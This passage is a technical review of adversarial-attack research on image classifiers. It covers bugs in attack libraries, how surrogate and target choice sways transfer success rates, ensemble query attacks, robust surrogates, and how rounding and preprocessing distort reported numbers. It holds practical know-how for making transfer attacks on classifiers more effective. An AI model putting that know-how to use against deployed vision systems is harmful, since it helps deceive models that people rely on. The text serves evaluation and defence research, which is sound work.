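Some errors stop a run. The original code for the BB attack crashes unless every image in the batch is already misclassified after initialisation. Torchattacks' DeepFool fails if an image's label equals the number of classes, and one version of Foolbox's FMN reads beyond the end of an array. The paper's introduction reports five programming errors, but the discussion describes only these three. Crashes waste time but are unlikely to distort published results, because a run that crashes produces no success rate to publish.

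The follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), summarises these results and warns against using library attacks without checking them, especially where safety or regulation is at stake. It contains no new measurements, so it does not independently confirm the first study. It also attributes APGD's 90.9% score to AdvLib, but the 2024 tables list that score under the original code. AdvLib's scores on the same five models average about 81%.

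The AttackBench team wrote some of the code that performed best in the benchmark. Two of its members, Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed, wrote AdvLib, and team members also invented several of the highest-ranked attacks, including σ-zero, FMN and DDN. The team published the benchmark's code, so outsiders can check whether this overlap affected the rankings.

### PGD code that discards its successes

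*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six ways in which a direct attack can go wrong and make a model look more robust than it is. The third, F3, is labelled "Implementation Errors", but its description covers only one specific fault, in which the attack returns the last image it produced even if that image doesn't fool the model and an earlier one did.

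Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6 returns the last image even if an earlier one fooled the model. They thought earlier versions very probably had the same fault. Later releases may behave differently. In 2024 Cinà and colleagues still described returning the last image as typical of many implementations, but they cited Pintor and colleagues for this, so it isn't evidence that anyone had checked again. Anyone who relies on a particular version can test it by saving the image after every step and looking for successes that are missing from the output. The fault doesn't show up in AttackBench's scores, because AttackBench's wrapper saves the best image itself.

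The fault matters most when the loss changes erratically from one point to the next. Pintor and colleagues reran published tests of several defences on 100 images each. PGD found a successful adversarial example and then discarded it on 23% of images against k-winners-take-all, a defence that makes gradients noisy, and on 33% against a defence that randomly transforms its input. This never happened against an undefended network or an adversarially trained one.

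In the published test of k-winners-take-all, the model's accuracy under attack was 67%. Pintor and colleagues' repaired attack reduced it to 9%, but they also averaged out the noise and ran more steps. If the 23% is a share of all 100 images, returning the best image would alone have lowered accuracy only to about 44%.

### Which differences should affect transfer

Both studies mainly test attacks run directly on the target, so their results don't apply to transfer attacks. AttackBench also ranks attacks higher when they find smaller perturbations. A transfer attack can use its whole perturbation budget, and an image that only just crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may not cross the target's. An attack near the top of the AttackBench ranking could therefore transfer badly.

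Pintor and colleagues tested transfer in one experiment. The target compressed each image as a JPEG and had an extra layer that makes gradients misleading, so the researchers built adversarial examples on the undefended network and tested them on the defended one. The target's accuracy was 74% on examples from DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, although the figure in an appendix is 85%. On examples from APGD, accuracy was 51% with the cross-entropy loss and 70% with the DLR loss.

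The experiment used only 100 images and a surrogate very similar to the target, but a 19-point gap between two losses in the same attack is hard to attribute to chance. The better loss also depends on the model. In a direct attack on one defence that tries to detect adversarial examples, APGD reduced accuracy to 3% with cross-entropy but only to 68% with DLR. Against defensive distillation, a defence that makes the usual gradients vanish, DLR reduced accuracy to zero while cross-entropy left it at 99%. A transfer paper that names the attack but not the loss therefore omits a choice that can greatly affect the results.

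Jin and colleagues' description of I-FGSM allows the attack to stop at the first success on the surrogate, which can leave much of the budget unused. Suppose the budget is 16 levels, each step is 1.6, and the surrogate's answer is wrong after three steps. If the code stops there, no pixel value has moved by more than 4.8 levels. Code that completes all ten steps can move each value by up to 16 levels. Both runs would count as successes on the surrogate, but the perturbations tested on the target would be very different.

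Whether the code returns the last image or the best one matters less when the surrogate is an ordinary network, because iterative attacks fool such networks almost every time and later iterations seldom undo a success. How the code defines "best" matters more. Choosing the image with the highest loss on the surrogate will usually select a late one, whereas choosing the smallest successful perturbation has much the same effect as stopping early. An F3 fault might explain why VMI fooled one of Yu and colleagues' surrogates less often than MI did, but it would be unlikely to reverse their order on almost every target.

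AutoAttack, a widely used package that runs several attacks in turn, has a related problem. If none of its attacks fools the model, it returns the original image. This makes no difference in a direct test, where the attempt has failed anyway, but in a transfer test the discarded altered image might have fooled the target. Suppose the attacks fail on 400 of 1,000 images against a robust surrogate, and 30% of those failed attempts would have fooled the target. Returning the originals would then lower the measured success rate by up to 12 points. A scoring rule that counts only images that fooled the surrogate would hide the problem.

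The step size and the number of steps limit how much of the budget an attack can use. Ten steps of 1/255 can't change a pixel value by more than 10/255, even if the stated budget is 16/255. With a step size of 2/255, an attack can reach that budget in eight steps. A library default carried over from another experiment could keep an attack from using its full budget without anyone noticing.

Omitting the sign function, as Papernot and colleagues' printed formula does, can greatly weaken both direct and transfer attacks. Pintor and colleagues examined two defences whose original evaluations used versions of PGD with raw gradients, which were so small that they barely changed the image. One defence kept 77% accuracy in that test. Restoring the standard update and increasing the steps from 50 to 100 reduced its accuracy to 1%.

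Running more steps can strengthen an attack made directly on the target model. One published test of a group of networks trained to differ from one another used ten steps of PGD and reported 48% accuracy. Pintor and colleagues reduced that accuracy to zero with 100 steps. In a transfer attack, however, more steps can make the result worse, as Zhao and colleagues found for MI-FGSM.

PGD's random start appears to matter little for transfer. Li and colleagues tried PGD and I-FGSM in many combinations with other techniques, and the two performed similarly, with PGD slightly worse in most cases.

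Some differences in code don't affect the result. Dividing MI-FGSM's gradients by the mean of their absolute values instead of the sum multiplies every normalised gradient, and therefore the running total, by the number of pixel values. The signs don't change, so the image stays the same. Leaving out the division can change the image. Suppose the second gradient in the first section's three-pixel example were ten times larger, at (−0.20, −0.50, 0.30). Normalising would cancel the extra size, and the first pixel value would still go up. Adding the raw gradients gives 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 for that pixel, so its value would go down.

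A similar error can arise when the code divides by a sum taken over the whole batch. The weight of each step in an image's running total then depends on the other images in the batch, so the result can change with the batch size or the order of the files.

### Shifting the image or blurring the gradient

The translation-invariant attack (TI-FGSM) exists in two versions that do different things under one name. Its inventors wanted a perturbation that would still work if the image moved a few pixels, in the hope that it would depend less on the surrogate's peculiarities. The direct way to get one is to shift the image, compute the gradient, shift the gradient back, and average the results over many shifts. If S_ij moves an image by i pixels horizontally and j vertically, and w_ij is the weight given to that shift, the attack uses

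$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, S_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla_x J(S_{ij}(x), y)\big) \approx W * \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

Computing the left side for shifts of up to 7 pixels in each direction would require 225 gradients at every step. The right side uses one gradient instead, on the assumption that a small shift of the image hardly changes the gradient. The average then amounts to blurring that gradient with a grid of weights W (the asterisk means convolution).

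Blurring the gradient can change the direction of the attack. For example, if three adjacent gradient entries are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, and the blur gives a weight of one half to each entry and one quarter to each neighbour, the middle entry becomes 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.125. Its sign is now positive, so the attack raises the pixel value instead of lowering it. Across a whole image, blurring tends to produce larger patches of pixels that change in the same direction.

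Li and colleagues used a version that shifts the input because they found it more effective than the blur the inventors had suggested. They do not give the size of the difference in the main text. They computed only one gradient per step, so their version covers different shifts over the course of the attack instead of averaging them all at once.

The approximation may be part of the reason. Convolutional networks respond similarly to an image and a slightly shifted copy of it, but in a vision transformer a small shift changes the contents of every patch. Four of Li and colleagues' ten surrogates were transformers. Whatever the cause, readers can't be sure which attack a paper ran if it reports a baseline as "TI" without naming the version.

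Li and colleagues made a similar change to two other attacks, SI-FGSM, which rescales an image's pixel values, and Admix, which also blends in other images. The original code for both averages gradients over several altered copies of the image at each step, but Li and colleagues used one copy to save computation. Adding either version to their best combination of other techniques slightly weakened the attack, raising the targets' average accuracy from 42.42% to 43.12% with SI-FGSM and to 44.11% with Admix. They suggest that the combined alterations distort the image too much. Using a single copy may also have contributed, and rerunning the attack with the original number of copies would help separate the two explanations.

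### Comparing two versions, and variation between seeds

The 18-point gap between two collections on MI-FGSM may not come from their code. A cleaner test would give both versions the same surrogate weights, image and budget, then compare the perturbed images after each step. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM should produce identical images after the first step, since MI-FGSM's running total of gradients starts from zero. If two versions of MI-FGSM differ at that point, the cause is the loss, the preprocessing or the step size. If they first differ after the second step, they probably handle momentum differently.

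For attacks with random transformations, both versions also need the same random draws. Otherwise even two correct versions will usually have slightly different success rates. If image i fools the target with probability pᵢ over repeated runs, and the draws for different images are independent, the standard deviation of the success rate across seeds is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

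Images that always or never fool the target add nothing to the variance between runs. Suppose that among 1,000 images an attack always succeeds on 400, never succeeds on another 400, and succeeds half the time on the remaining 200. Its average success rate is 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The difference between two such attacks, each run once, has a standard deviation of 1 point, so a half-point lead could easily arise by chance. With five seeds for each attack, that standard deviation falls to about 0.45 points.

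The variation can be larger if the code draws one random transformation for a whole batch instead of one per image. In the same example, if there are 20 batches with ten uncertain images in each, the standard deviation rises from 0.7 to 2.2 points in the extreme case where the attack always succeeds or fails on all ten images in a batch together. Two versions of an attack could have the same average success rate but differ widely in how much that rate varies between runs.

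## How the choice of surrogate and target models changes the result

Replacing the surrogate or target model in a transfer experiment can change the success rate by more than 70 percentage points, even with identical code and settings. It can also change which of two attacks has the higher success rate, so a paper's conclusions depend partly on its choice of models.

### Twelve attacks and eighteen targets

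Yu and colleagues tested twelve attacks using seven surrogates and eighteen targets, though some of the attacks work only on certain surrogates. The targets were four convolutional networks, seven vision transformers, four spiking networks and three dynamic networks. A spiking network passes discrete pulses between its units over time, and the ones in this study were converted from trained convolutional networks. A dynamic network first processes a reduced copy of the image, then processes smaller regions only if its confidence is low.

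The table gives some of the success rates for three attacks. DI randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation, and SGM and LinBP change how gradients are backpropagated through the surrogate.

| Target | DI from ViT-B/16 | DI from ResNet-50 | LinBP from ResNet-50 | SGM from ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 38.82% | 76.30% | 91.50% | 85.40% |
| DenseNet-121 | 38.80% | 85.40% | 92.88% | 84.62% |
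| Inception-v3 | 31.80% | 43.54% | 55.60% | 42.50% |
| ViT-S/16 | 87.76% | 12.06% | 15.16% | 21.58% |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.60% | 2.88% | 2.74% | 4.78% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 63.78% | 7.06% | 7.38% | 12.42% |
| Swin-B | 53.36% | 8.78% | 11.30% | 14.58% |

The first three targets are convolutional networks and the rest are transformers. Against ViT-L/16, DI succeeds on 78.60% of images when the surrogate is a transformer and on 2.88% when it is ResNet-50. Transfer is also asymmetric. ResNet-50 is fooled by 36.66% of the DI examples built on ViT-B/16, but ViT-B/16 is fooled by only 7.12% of those built on ResNet-50.

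SGM relies on the skip connections in a residual network such as ResNet-50. Each block in such a network computes z + f(z), its input plus a correction. If we treat z as a single number, the gradient passing back through the block is multiplied by 1 + f′(z), where the 1 comes from the skip connection. SGM shrinks the other term:

$$1 + f'(z) \;\longrightarrow\; 1 + \gamma f'(z), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

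Suppose f′ is 0.8 in each of two consecutive blocks. Together, the blocks multiply the ordinary gradient by 1.8² = 3.24, of which 1, or 31%, comes from the path that uses only skip connections. With γ = 0.5, the factor is 1.4² = 1.96, and that path's share rises to 51%.

LinBP computes the loss normally, then computes the gradient as if some of the network's nonlinear layers were absent. The usual nonlinear layer, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so it blocks the gradient wherever its input was negative.

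In Yu and colleagues' results, LinBP beats SGM on all three convolutional targets (VGG, DenseNet and Inception) and loses to it on all seven transformers. LinBP averages 80.0% and SGM 70.8% on the convolutional networks, compared with 11.4% and 16.3% on the transformers. Testing only the convolutional networks would therefore show a clear win for LinBP, but SGM is slightly ahead across all ten targets, at 32.6% to 32.0%. With targets like these, LinBP has the higher overall average if more than about 35% of them are convolutional.

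Other pairs of attacks also swap rank when the target changes. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TI does worse than plain PGD on VGG-16 (31.16% against 40.86%) but much better on a dynamic network built from ResNet-50 (23.68% against 7.65%). The second result depends on the confidence threshold at which the dynamic network stops processing an image. Yu and colleagues report results at the threshold where most attacks did worst, but they note that TI was an exception, so their choice favoured TI. The size of the image regions the network examines also matters, and raising it from 96 to 128 pixels increased DI's success rate from 16.92% to 35.56%.

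Some of the variation between targets may come from errors they would make without any attack. Yu and colleagues kept only images that all seven surrogates classified correctly, but did not require the other eleven targets to classify them correctly. The spiking networks looked especially vulnerable, which the researchers attribute to the way spiking units respond to small changes. If converting the networks also lowered their accuracy on unaltered photographs, some of this apparent vulnerability is unrelated to the attacks. Publishing each target's error rate on the clean images would show whether this is the case.

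### Ten networks in both roles

Li and colleagues used ten networks as both surrogates and targets, with each surrogate attacking the other nine. They report the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. With I-FGSM, the averages ranged from 87.79% when ResNet-50 was the surrogate to 95.46% when it was EfficientNetV2-M, a newer convolutional network. A stronger base optimiser separated the surrogates more clearly, with averages from 32.74% for ViT-B to 58.62% for Inception-v3. Inception-v3, the surrogate used for many of the early results in this field, was therefore the weakest of the ten under the stronger optimiser.

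The surrogate can also determine whether an added technique helps. With ConvNeXt-B as the surrogate, a convolutional network that uses some design principles from transformers, adding LinBP to the stronger optimiser reduced the targets' average accuracy from 33.64% to 18.81%, one of the best results in the study. With EfficientNetV2-M, the same addition raised the targets' average accuracy from 52.98% to 90.10%, making the attack almost ineffective.

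Li and colleagues recommend transformers as surrogates, partly because of their results with SGM. The targets' average accuracy was 31.97% on SGM examples built on ResNet-50 and 28.80% on those built on ViT-B. But each average excludes the surrogate itself, so the two cover different sets of targets. The ResNet-50 figure includes ViT-B, a hard target, while the ViT-B figure includes ResNet-50 instead.

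| Target | SGM from ResNet-50 | SGM from ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.72% | 28.32% |
| Inception-v3 | 7.92% | 36.40% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 29.42% | 37.24% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.52% | 33.66% |
| DeiT-B | 47.64% | 28.76% |
| BEiT-B | 36.82% | 15.60% |
| Swin-B | 47.66% | 23.26% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 38.70% | 25.92% |
| Average of these eight | 29.9% | 28.6% |

On the eight targets that ViT-B and ResNet-50 share, ViT-B's lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 1.3. ResNet-50 is the better surrogate against all four convolutional networks, and ViT-B is better against the other four. ViT-B's results are more even, with a worst result of 37.24% compared with 48.32% for ResNet-50, which is a reasonable argument for using ViT-B when the target is unknown.

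Li and colleagues also conclude that transferring from transformers to convolutional networks seems easier than the reverse. Their figures and Yu and colleagues' results for DI are consistent with that, but the reason may be that older convolutional networks are easy to fool. VGG-19 correctly classifies 28.32% of the examples made on ViT-B but only 2.72% of those made on ResNet-50, so ViT-B is a much weaker surrogate against it than ResNet-50.

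Testing on too few targets can also hide an attack's weakness. GAPF trains a generator network to produce perturbations instead of optimising them separately for each image. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, GAPF reduced VGG-19's accuracy to 6.20%, about the same as the 7.14% from Li and colleagues' stronger optimiser. Testing only on VGG-19 would have missed the large difference on ViT-B, where accuracy was 85.76% under GAPF and 49.48% under the optimiser.

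The choice of targets can also affect tuning. Li and colleagues tuned each method's settings on 500 separate images, using the same ten networks that later served as targets. Li and colleagues then repeated the comparison on fifteen more networks, because a real attacker could not tune against the target this way. The conclusions held, except that LinBP on ConvNeXt-B moved into first place.

### One architecture, several sets of weights

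Three of the networks in Li and colleagues' study, ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, have the same architecture but were trained differently. This difference can matter a lot for SE, an attack designed for transformers. A vision transformer gathers information about the whole image in a "class token", which it updates in each block and normally passes to a classifier only at the end. SE passes the token from every block to that classifier and adds up the losses.

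With the stronger optimiser, adding SE on DeiT-B cut the targets' average accuracy from 36.58% to 18.61%. Adding it on ViT-B raised accuracy from 32.74% to 35.93%, slightly weakening the attack. The two surrogates were tested against sets of nine targets that differ by one model, but changing one target in nine can shift the average by at most 11 points, and the SE results are 17 points apart. Differences in how the surrogates were trained probably explain the gap, as Li and colleagues also suggest. A paper that reported SE's results on "a ViT-B architecture" without identifying the weights would therefore omit the detail that determines whether SE strengthens the attack.

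ResNet-50 shows the same dependence. Several attacks in the study consist of retraining the surrogate and then running an ordinary attack on it.

| ResNet-50 surrogate | Target accuracy, I-FGSM | Target accuracy, stronger optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | 87.79% | 35.70% |
| LGV: models collected while retraining at a high learning rate | 74.84% | 31.82% |
| MoreBayesian: retrained as a Bayesian model | 63.40% | 27.09% |
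| DRA: retrained to push examples away from natural images | 48.55% | 51.10% |
| RFA: adversarially trained | 47.49% | 43.00% |

All five rows use the same architecture and nine targets, but the values in the last column span 24 points. Two of the changes that most improve I-FGSM weaken the stronger attack.

How long the surrogate trained also matters. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) built its examples on networks saved before training finished. These examples beat the previous best method in its comparison, a refined version of MI-FGSM, by seven to ten percentage points. The undertrained surrogates also did better than surrogates with the target's own architecture and training procedure, which researchers had assumed were the worst case for the target. A defence tested only against such matching surrogates may therefore look safer than it is.

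Weights can also change without the researcher noticing. In torchvision, the model library that accompanies PyTorch, ResNet-50 has two sets of ImageNet weights. The older set, `IMAGENET1K_V1`, has about 76% accuracy on the standard validation images, and `IMAGENET1K_V2`, trained with a longer and more elaborate recipe, has about 81%. Older code usually sets `pretrained=True`, which loads `IMAGENET1K_V1`, while newer code often sets `weights="DEFAULT"`, which currently loads `IMAGENET1K_V2`. Someone who updates an old script to remove a warning may therefore change the weights of the surrogate, the target or both.

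`DEFAULT` is an alias for the best weights in the installed release, so the weights it loads can change when the developers publish better ones. To avoid this, a paper can name `IMAGENET1K_V1` or `IMAGENET1K_V2`, or record a checksum, a short code computed from the contents of the weight file. Running one copy of MI-FGSM with both sets of weights would show whether the weights contribute to the 18-point gap between the two public collections.

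### Pools of surrogates and feedback from the target

*How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) reports that an attacker who doesn't know the target and picks a surrogate at random may do far worse than one who only queries the target. It proposes FiT, a method that uses a few preliminary queries to choose the most promising surrogate.

Another approach is to attack several surrogates at once. If Jᵢ is the loss of surrogate i and wᵢ its weight, an ensemble attack looks for a perturbation δ within the budget that maximises the weighted sum:

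$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, J_i(x+\delta, y)$$

The simplest ensemble attack gives every surrogate the same weight. More elaborate versions submit the resulting image to the target, use its response to adjust the weights, and repeat. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) introduced one of these, BASES. Earlier query attacks searched over an image's pixels, or over a smaller space derived from them, whereas BASES searches over one weight per surrogate. The paper reports that, with 20 surrogates, targeted attacks on a variety of models succeeded after about three queries on average, at least 30 times fewer than existing methods needed.

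Brau and colleagues built TransferBench to test whether an attack's success comes from the feedback or from the pool of surrogates. Earlier methods are hard to compare because their pools differ so much. Of the eight attacks that Brau and colleagues list, six used three or four surrogates, DSWEA used ten and BASES used twenty. If the BASES pool contains a model closely related to the target, weighting the surrogates equally might already be enough for the attack to succeed.

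The benchmark varies how the surrogates relate to the target. In the homogeneous scenario, the surrogates and target come from similar architecture families, while in the heterogeneous scenario they come from different ones. The robust scenario keeps the architectures similar but uses a target trained to resist adversarial examples. The ImageNet tests use eight targets. The paper's abstract gives 17 settings across the two datasets, but the project website gives 16, and there seems to be no published explanation for the difference.

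The methods also face baselines that don't use the target's responses to adjust anything. One of these simply checks whether the target has been fooled and, if not, tries again with the weights unchanged. This is an important control because repeated attempts succeed more often even if the attacker learns nothing. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

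$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 40% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%. A method that reaches 78% after three queries has therefore gained nothing from adjusting its weights, even though its success rate is almost double that of a single attempt. Real attempts on the same image are not independent, so the gain from repetition would usually be smaller.

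Brau and colleagues found that success depended mostly on the pool of surrogates. Surrogates similar to the target transferred well, and success fell sharply when the model families differed. According to the conference poster, adjusting the surrogates' weights never improved on the equal-weight average, and checking for success without adjusting them did better. The abstract makes a weaker claim, that adjusting the weights has "little to no" benefit. According to the slides, existing methods do worse than the baselines in every scenario, and attacking robust targets remains an open problem.

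*Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (2024) had already reported part of this pattern. Existing ensemble methods performed satisfactorily when convolutional surrogates attacked convolutional targets, but their success rates dropped significantly when convolutional surrogates attacked vision transformers. Success rates also dropped when the ensemble contained both types of model.

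The TransferBench finding applies to the methods, pools and query limits that Brau and colleagues tested, so it doesn't rule out a better way of using feedback. It is also compatible with FiT, because if the choice of surrogates matters most, a few queries may be more useful for finding a suitable surrogate than for adjusting weights within an unsuitable pool.

### Robust surrogates and robust targets

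Training can make two models differ as much as architecture does. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels, has an especially large effect. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested nine transfer attacks and four attacks that query the target on two ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, using 5,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. With an ordinary WideResNet-50-2 as its surrogate, the transfer attack LGV fooled the ordinary network 90.11% of the time and the adversarially trained one 2.92% of the time.

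Robust targets make it hard to rank attacks at this budget. On the trained ResNet-50, MI-FGSM succeeded on 1.68% of images and VMI-FGSM on 1.89%, a difference of about ten images out of 5,000. On a trained ResNet-18, MI-FGSM did slightly better, with 1.28% against 1.24% for VMI-FGSM. Chance in the selection of images could easily produce either gap.

Djilani and colleagues' results on their ordinary target are more informative about the dispute over variance tuning. VMI succeeded on 94.79% of images and MI on 88.79%, apparently with a budget of 16/255. With five times as many steps, the figures were 99.06% and 93.79%. The researchers reused the original code for each attack, and none of them worked on the papers that introduced or reviewed VMI. Their results support the claim that VMI transfers better, at least between two closely related residual networks. They also make it less likely that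 Yu and colleagues found the opposite because they used more steps, although the step sizes may have differed.

Djilani and colleagues then changed the surrogate, for most attacks comparing an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 with a robust network of the same architecture. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, the robust surrogates lowered success rates by 35.19 percentage points on average. The success rate of GHOST, which randomly alters the surrogate's skip connections, fell from 49.36% to 17.95%. Against robust targets, the robust surrogates raised success rates by an average of 6.42 percentage points (6.49 in the paper's introduction). GHOST's success rate on a robust Swin-L rose from 0.53% to 8.16%.

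One theory the paper lists would explain these results. Ordinary networks rely partly on faint patterns that people can't see but that correlate with the correct label. An attack on an ordinary surrogate can succeed by changing those patterns, which also fools other networks that use them. An adversarially trained target depends on them less, and so does a robust surrogate. An attack on a robust surrogate therefore has to change features that matter to both models, and a budget of 4/255 is seldom large enough to do that.

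LGV was a partial exception. With a robust surrogate, it still fooled the ordinary target 81.34% of the time, only 6 percentage points less than with an ordinary surrogate. LGV retrains its surrogate before attacking, which may undo some of the robust training.

A robust surrogate pool raised BASES's success rate against the most robust models from 1.26% to 12.55%. This comparison needs more care because, as Djilani and colleagues describe the experiment, the robust pool seems to have had two networks and the ordinary pool ten, so the number of surrogates changed along with their training. In a separate test with ordinary surrogates, doubling the number of queries against a robust target raised BASES's success rate only from 13.76% to 14.05%, which fits the TransferBench result. TREMBA, which uses queries differently, gained 5 percentage points from the same change.

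A target's robustness to direct attacks doesn't always predict its resistance to transfer attacks. One target combined a robust model with an ordinary one and ranked second on the leaderboard for direct attacks. Several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled plainly trained robust models that ranked much lower. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model was the weak point, because most surrogates are also ordinary models.

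Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, using many more models. They ran nine attacks on 78 CIFAR-10 targets, 66 of them defended, and on 85 ImageNet targets, 17 of them defended. For each dataset, they chose three defended surrogates: the least robust, the median and the most robust under AutoAttack.

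Against undefended targets, ordinary surrogates reduced accuracy by 49.20 points more than the best defended surrogate on CIFAR-10 and by 25.05 points more on ImageNet. Against defended targets, even the least successful defended surrogate reduced accuracy more than the ordinary ones did, by 4.61 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.71 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues also concluded that the exact robustness of a defended surrogate makes little difference. If so, an attacker who expects a defended target needs a defended surrogate, but not necessarily the most robust one. However, the study tested only three defended surrogates per dataset, so it could have missed a weak or nonlinear relationship.

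Including AutoAttack among the nine attacks may bias this comparison. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, which happens more often on a robust surrogate. Unless Fenaux and colleagues changed that behaviour, their AutoAttack results understate how well adversarial examples made on robust surrogates transfer.

These averages also suggest what an attacker should do when unsure whether the target is robust. If q is the probability that it is ordinary, Djilani and colleagues' figures make the two types of surrogate equally good when

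$$35.19\,q = 6.42\,(1-q), \qquad q \approx 0.15$$

An ordinary surrogate is the better choice unless the attacker is at least 85% sure that the target is robust. This threshold is rough because it averages over very different attacks, but it shows why knowing about a defence helps an attacker. Fenaux and colleagues analyse the choice of surrogate as a game and conclude that merely disclosing whether a model is defended can sometimes reduce its security.

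Li and colleagues' results for RFA seem to contradict both studies. Replacing the standard ResNet-50 surrogate with an adversarially trained one made I-FGSM far stronger, even though none of the nine targets was robust.

| | Djilani and colleagues | Fenaux and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust surrogates | WideResNet-101-2 for most attacks | three per dataset | one ResNet-50 |
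| Budget | 4/255 | 4/255 on ImageNet, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 |
| Effect on ordinary targets | 35.19 points weaker | 25.05 points weaker on ImageNet, 49.20 on CIFAR-10 | 40.30 points stronger with I-FGSM, 7.30 weaker with the stronger optimiser |
| Effect on robust targets | 6.42 points stronger | at least 1.71 points stronger on ImageNet, 4.61 on CIFAR-10 | not tested |

The base optimiser explains much of the conflict. I-FGSM tends to overfit to an ordinary surrogate, and a robust surrogate may prevent this by having fewer peculiarities to exploit. Attacks with momentum or input transformations already overfit less, so a robust surrogate helps them less. With the stronger optimiser, Li and colleagues' result agrees in direction with the others.

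It is still much smaller, at 7 points compared with 25 or more. The larger budget may help, because a perturbation built on a robust surrogate must be larger to change the features that both models use. The amount of adversarial training may also matter. Djilani and colleagues describe their own surrogates as "extremely robust" and contrast them with earlier work on models trained with mild perturbations. Light training may remove a surrogate's peculiarities without making its features too different from those of ordinary targets. The three studies differ in all these respects, so separating the causes would require a series of ResNet-50 surrogates with increasing amounts of adversarial training, each attacked with both optimisers at both budgets.

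## From the perturbed image to the reported number

After an attack finishes on the surrogate, researchers save the perturbed image, run it through the target's preprocessing, decide whether the target's output counts as a success, and calculate the success rate over thousands of images. Two groups could run the same attack code on the same models and report different success rates because they handled these steps differently.

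### Saving the image

The attack's output usually contains fractional pixel values, which the program has to round before saving the image as an ordinary PNG or JPEG. PNG keeps the rounded values exactly, but JPEG discards fine detail, which can change a pixel's value by several levels. A JPEG copy may therefore lose part of the perturbation, and some of its pixels may end up outside the budget.

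Rounding pixel values to whole numbers matters little when the perturbation is large. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, observed that it rarely changes the outcome of FGSM at a budget of 0.1, or about 25 pixel levels. Their own attack makes much smaller changes, so they count it as successful only if it still works after rounding. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) compared the success rates of a range of attack tools before and after conversion to whole-number images. It concluded that the problem was far more serious than researchers had thought and that ten of the tools could neither avoid nor reduce it.

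Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, compared three ways of removing the fraction: rounding to the nearest whole number, dropping the fraction, and rounding up. These are some of their success rates for direct attacks on classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Attack and model | Nearest | Fraction dropped | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, Inception-v3 | 98.74% | 95.90% | 95.58% |
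| MI-FGSM, ResNet-50 | 100.00% | 99.78% | 99.89% |
| Carlini and Wagner, Inception-v3 | 24.08% | 88.64% | 87.80% |
| Carlini and Wagner, ResNet-50 | 73.17% | 92.56% | 92.24% |

The choice of rounding method changes the result by about 3 points at most for MI-FGSM, but by 65 for Carlini and Wagner's attack on Inception-v3. The ordinary method, rounding to the nearest whole number, does worst there, probably because many of the attack's changes are smaller than half a level. If the attack lowers a pixel from 100 to 99.8, rounding to the nearest whole number restores the original 100, while dropping the fraction gives 99 and makes the change five times larger. Rounding up similarly enlarges small increases. Each of these two methods therefore preserves and enlarges about half of the perturbation.

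The MI-FGSM figures may not hold for transfer attacks. Zhu and colleagues allowed a maximum perturbation of 0.3, which would be about 77 levels if their pixel values ran from 0 to 1. They also give the number of steps as 10 in one sentence and 50 in another. An image well past the surrogate's decision boundary may be barely past the target's, where half a level could matter. The risk grows as the budget shrinks, since half a level is 3% of a budget of 16 levels but 12.5% of a budget of 4.

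As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues round each value in whichever direction raises the surrogate's loss. This brought almost every attack they tried on CIFAR-100 to between 98% and 100%. It also amounts to an extra attack step, so rounding a new method's images this way and the baselines' images normally would give the new method an advantage.

### Resizing and cropping by the target

Many classifiers resize an image and crop it to the center before classifying it. Li and colleagues describe the standard procedure for ResNet-50, which stretches the image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. If the attacker supplies a 224 by 224 image, cropping leaves only the central 77% of its area (0.875 squared), so the perturbation around the edges has no effect.

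Stretching also blends neighbouring pixels. Suppose a new pixel takes three quarters of its value from a pixel that the attack raised by 16 levels and one quarter from a neighbour that it lowered by 16. The new pixel rises by 0.75 × 16 − 0.25 × 16 = 8 levels, half the original change. Stretching would weaken a perturbation made of larger patches less than one that changes sign from pixel to pixel.

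Li and colleagues found that earlier studies had often skipped the target model's own preprocessing, feeding adversarial examples straight into the target or only resizing them to fit. They built I-FGSM examples on ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with and without each target's preprocessing. Restoring it raised the targets' mean accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%. They saw similar changes with other surrogates and attacks.

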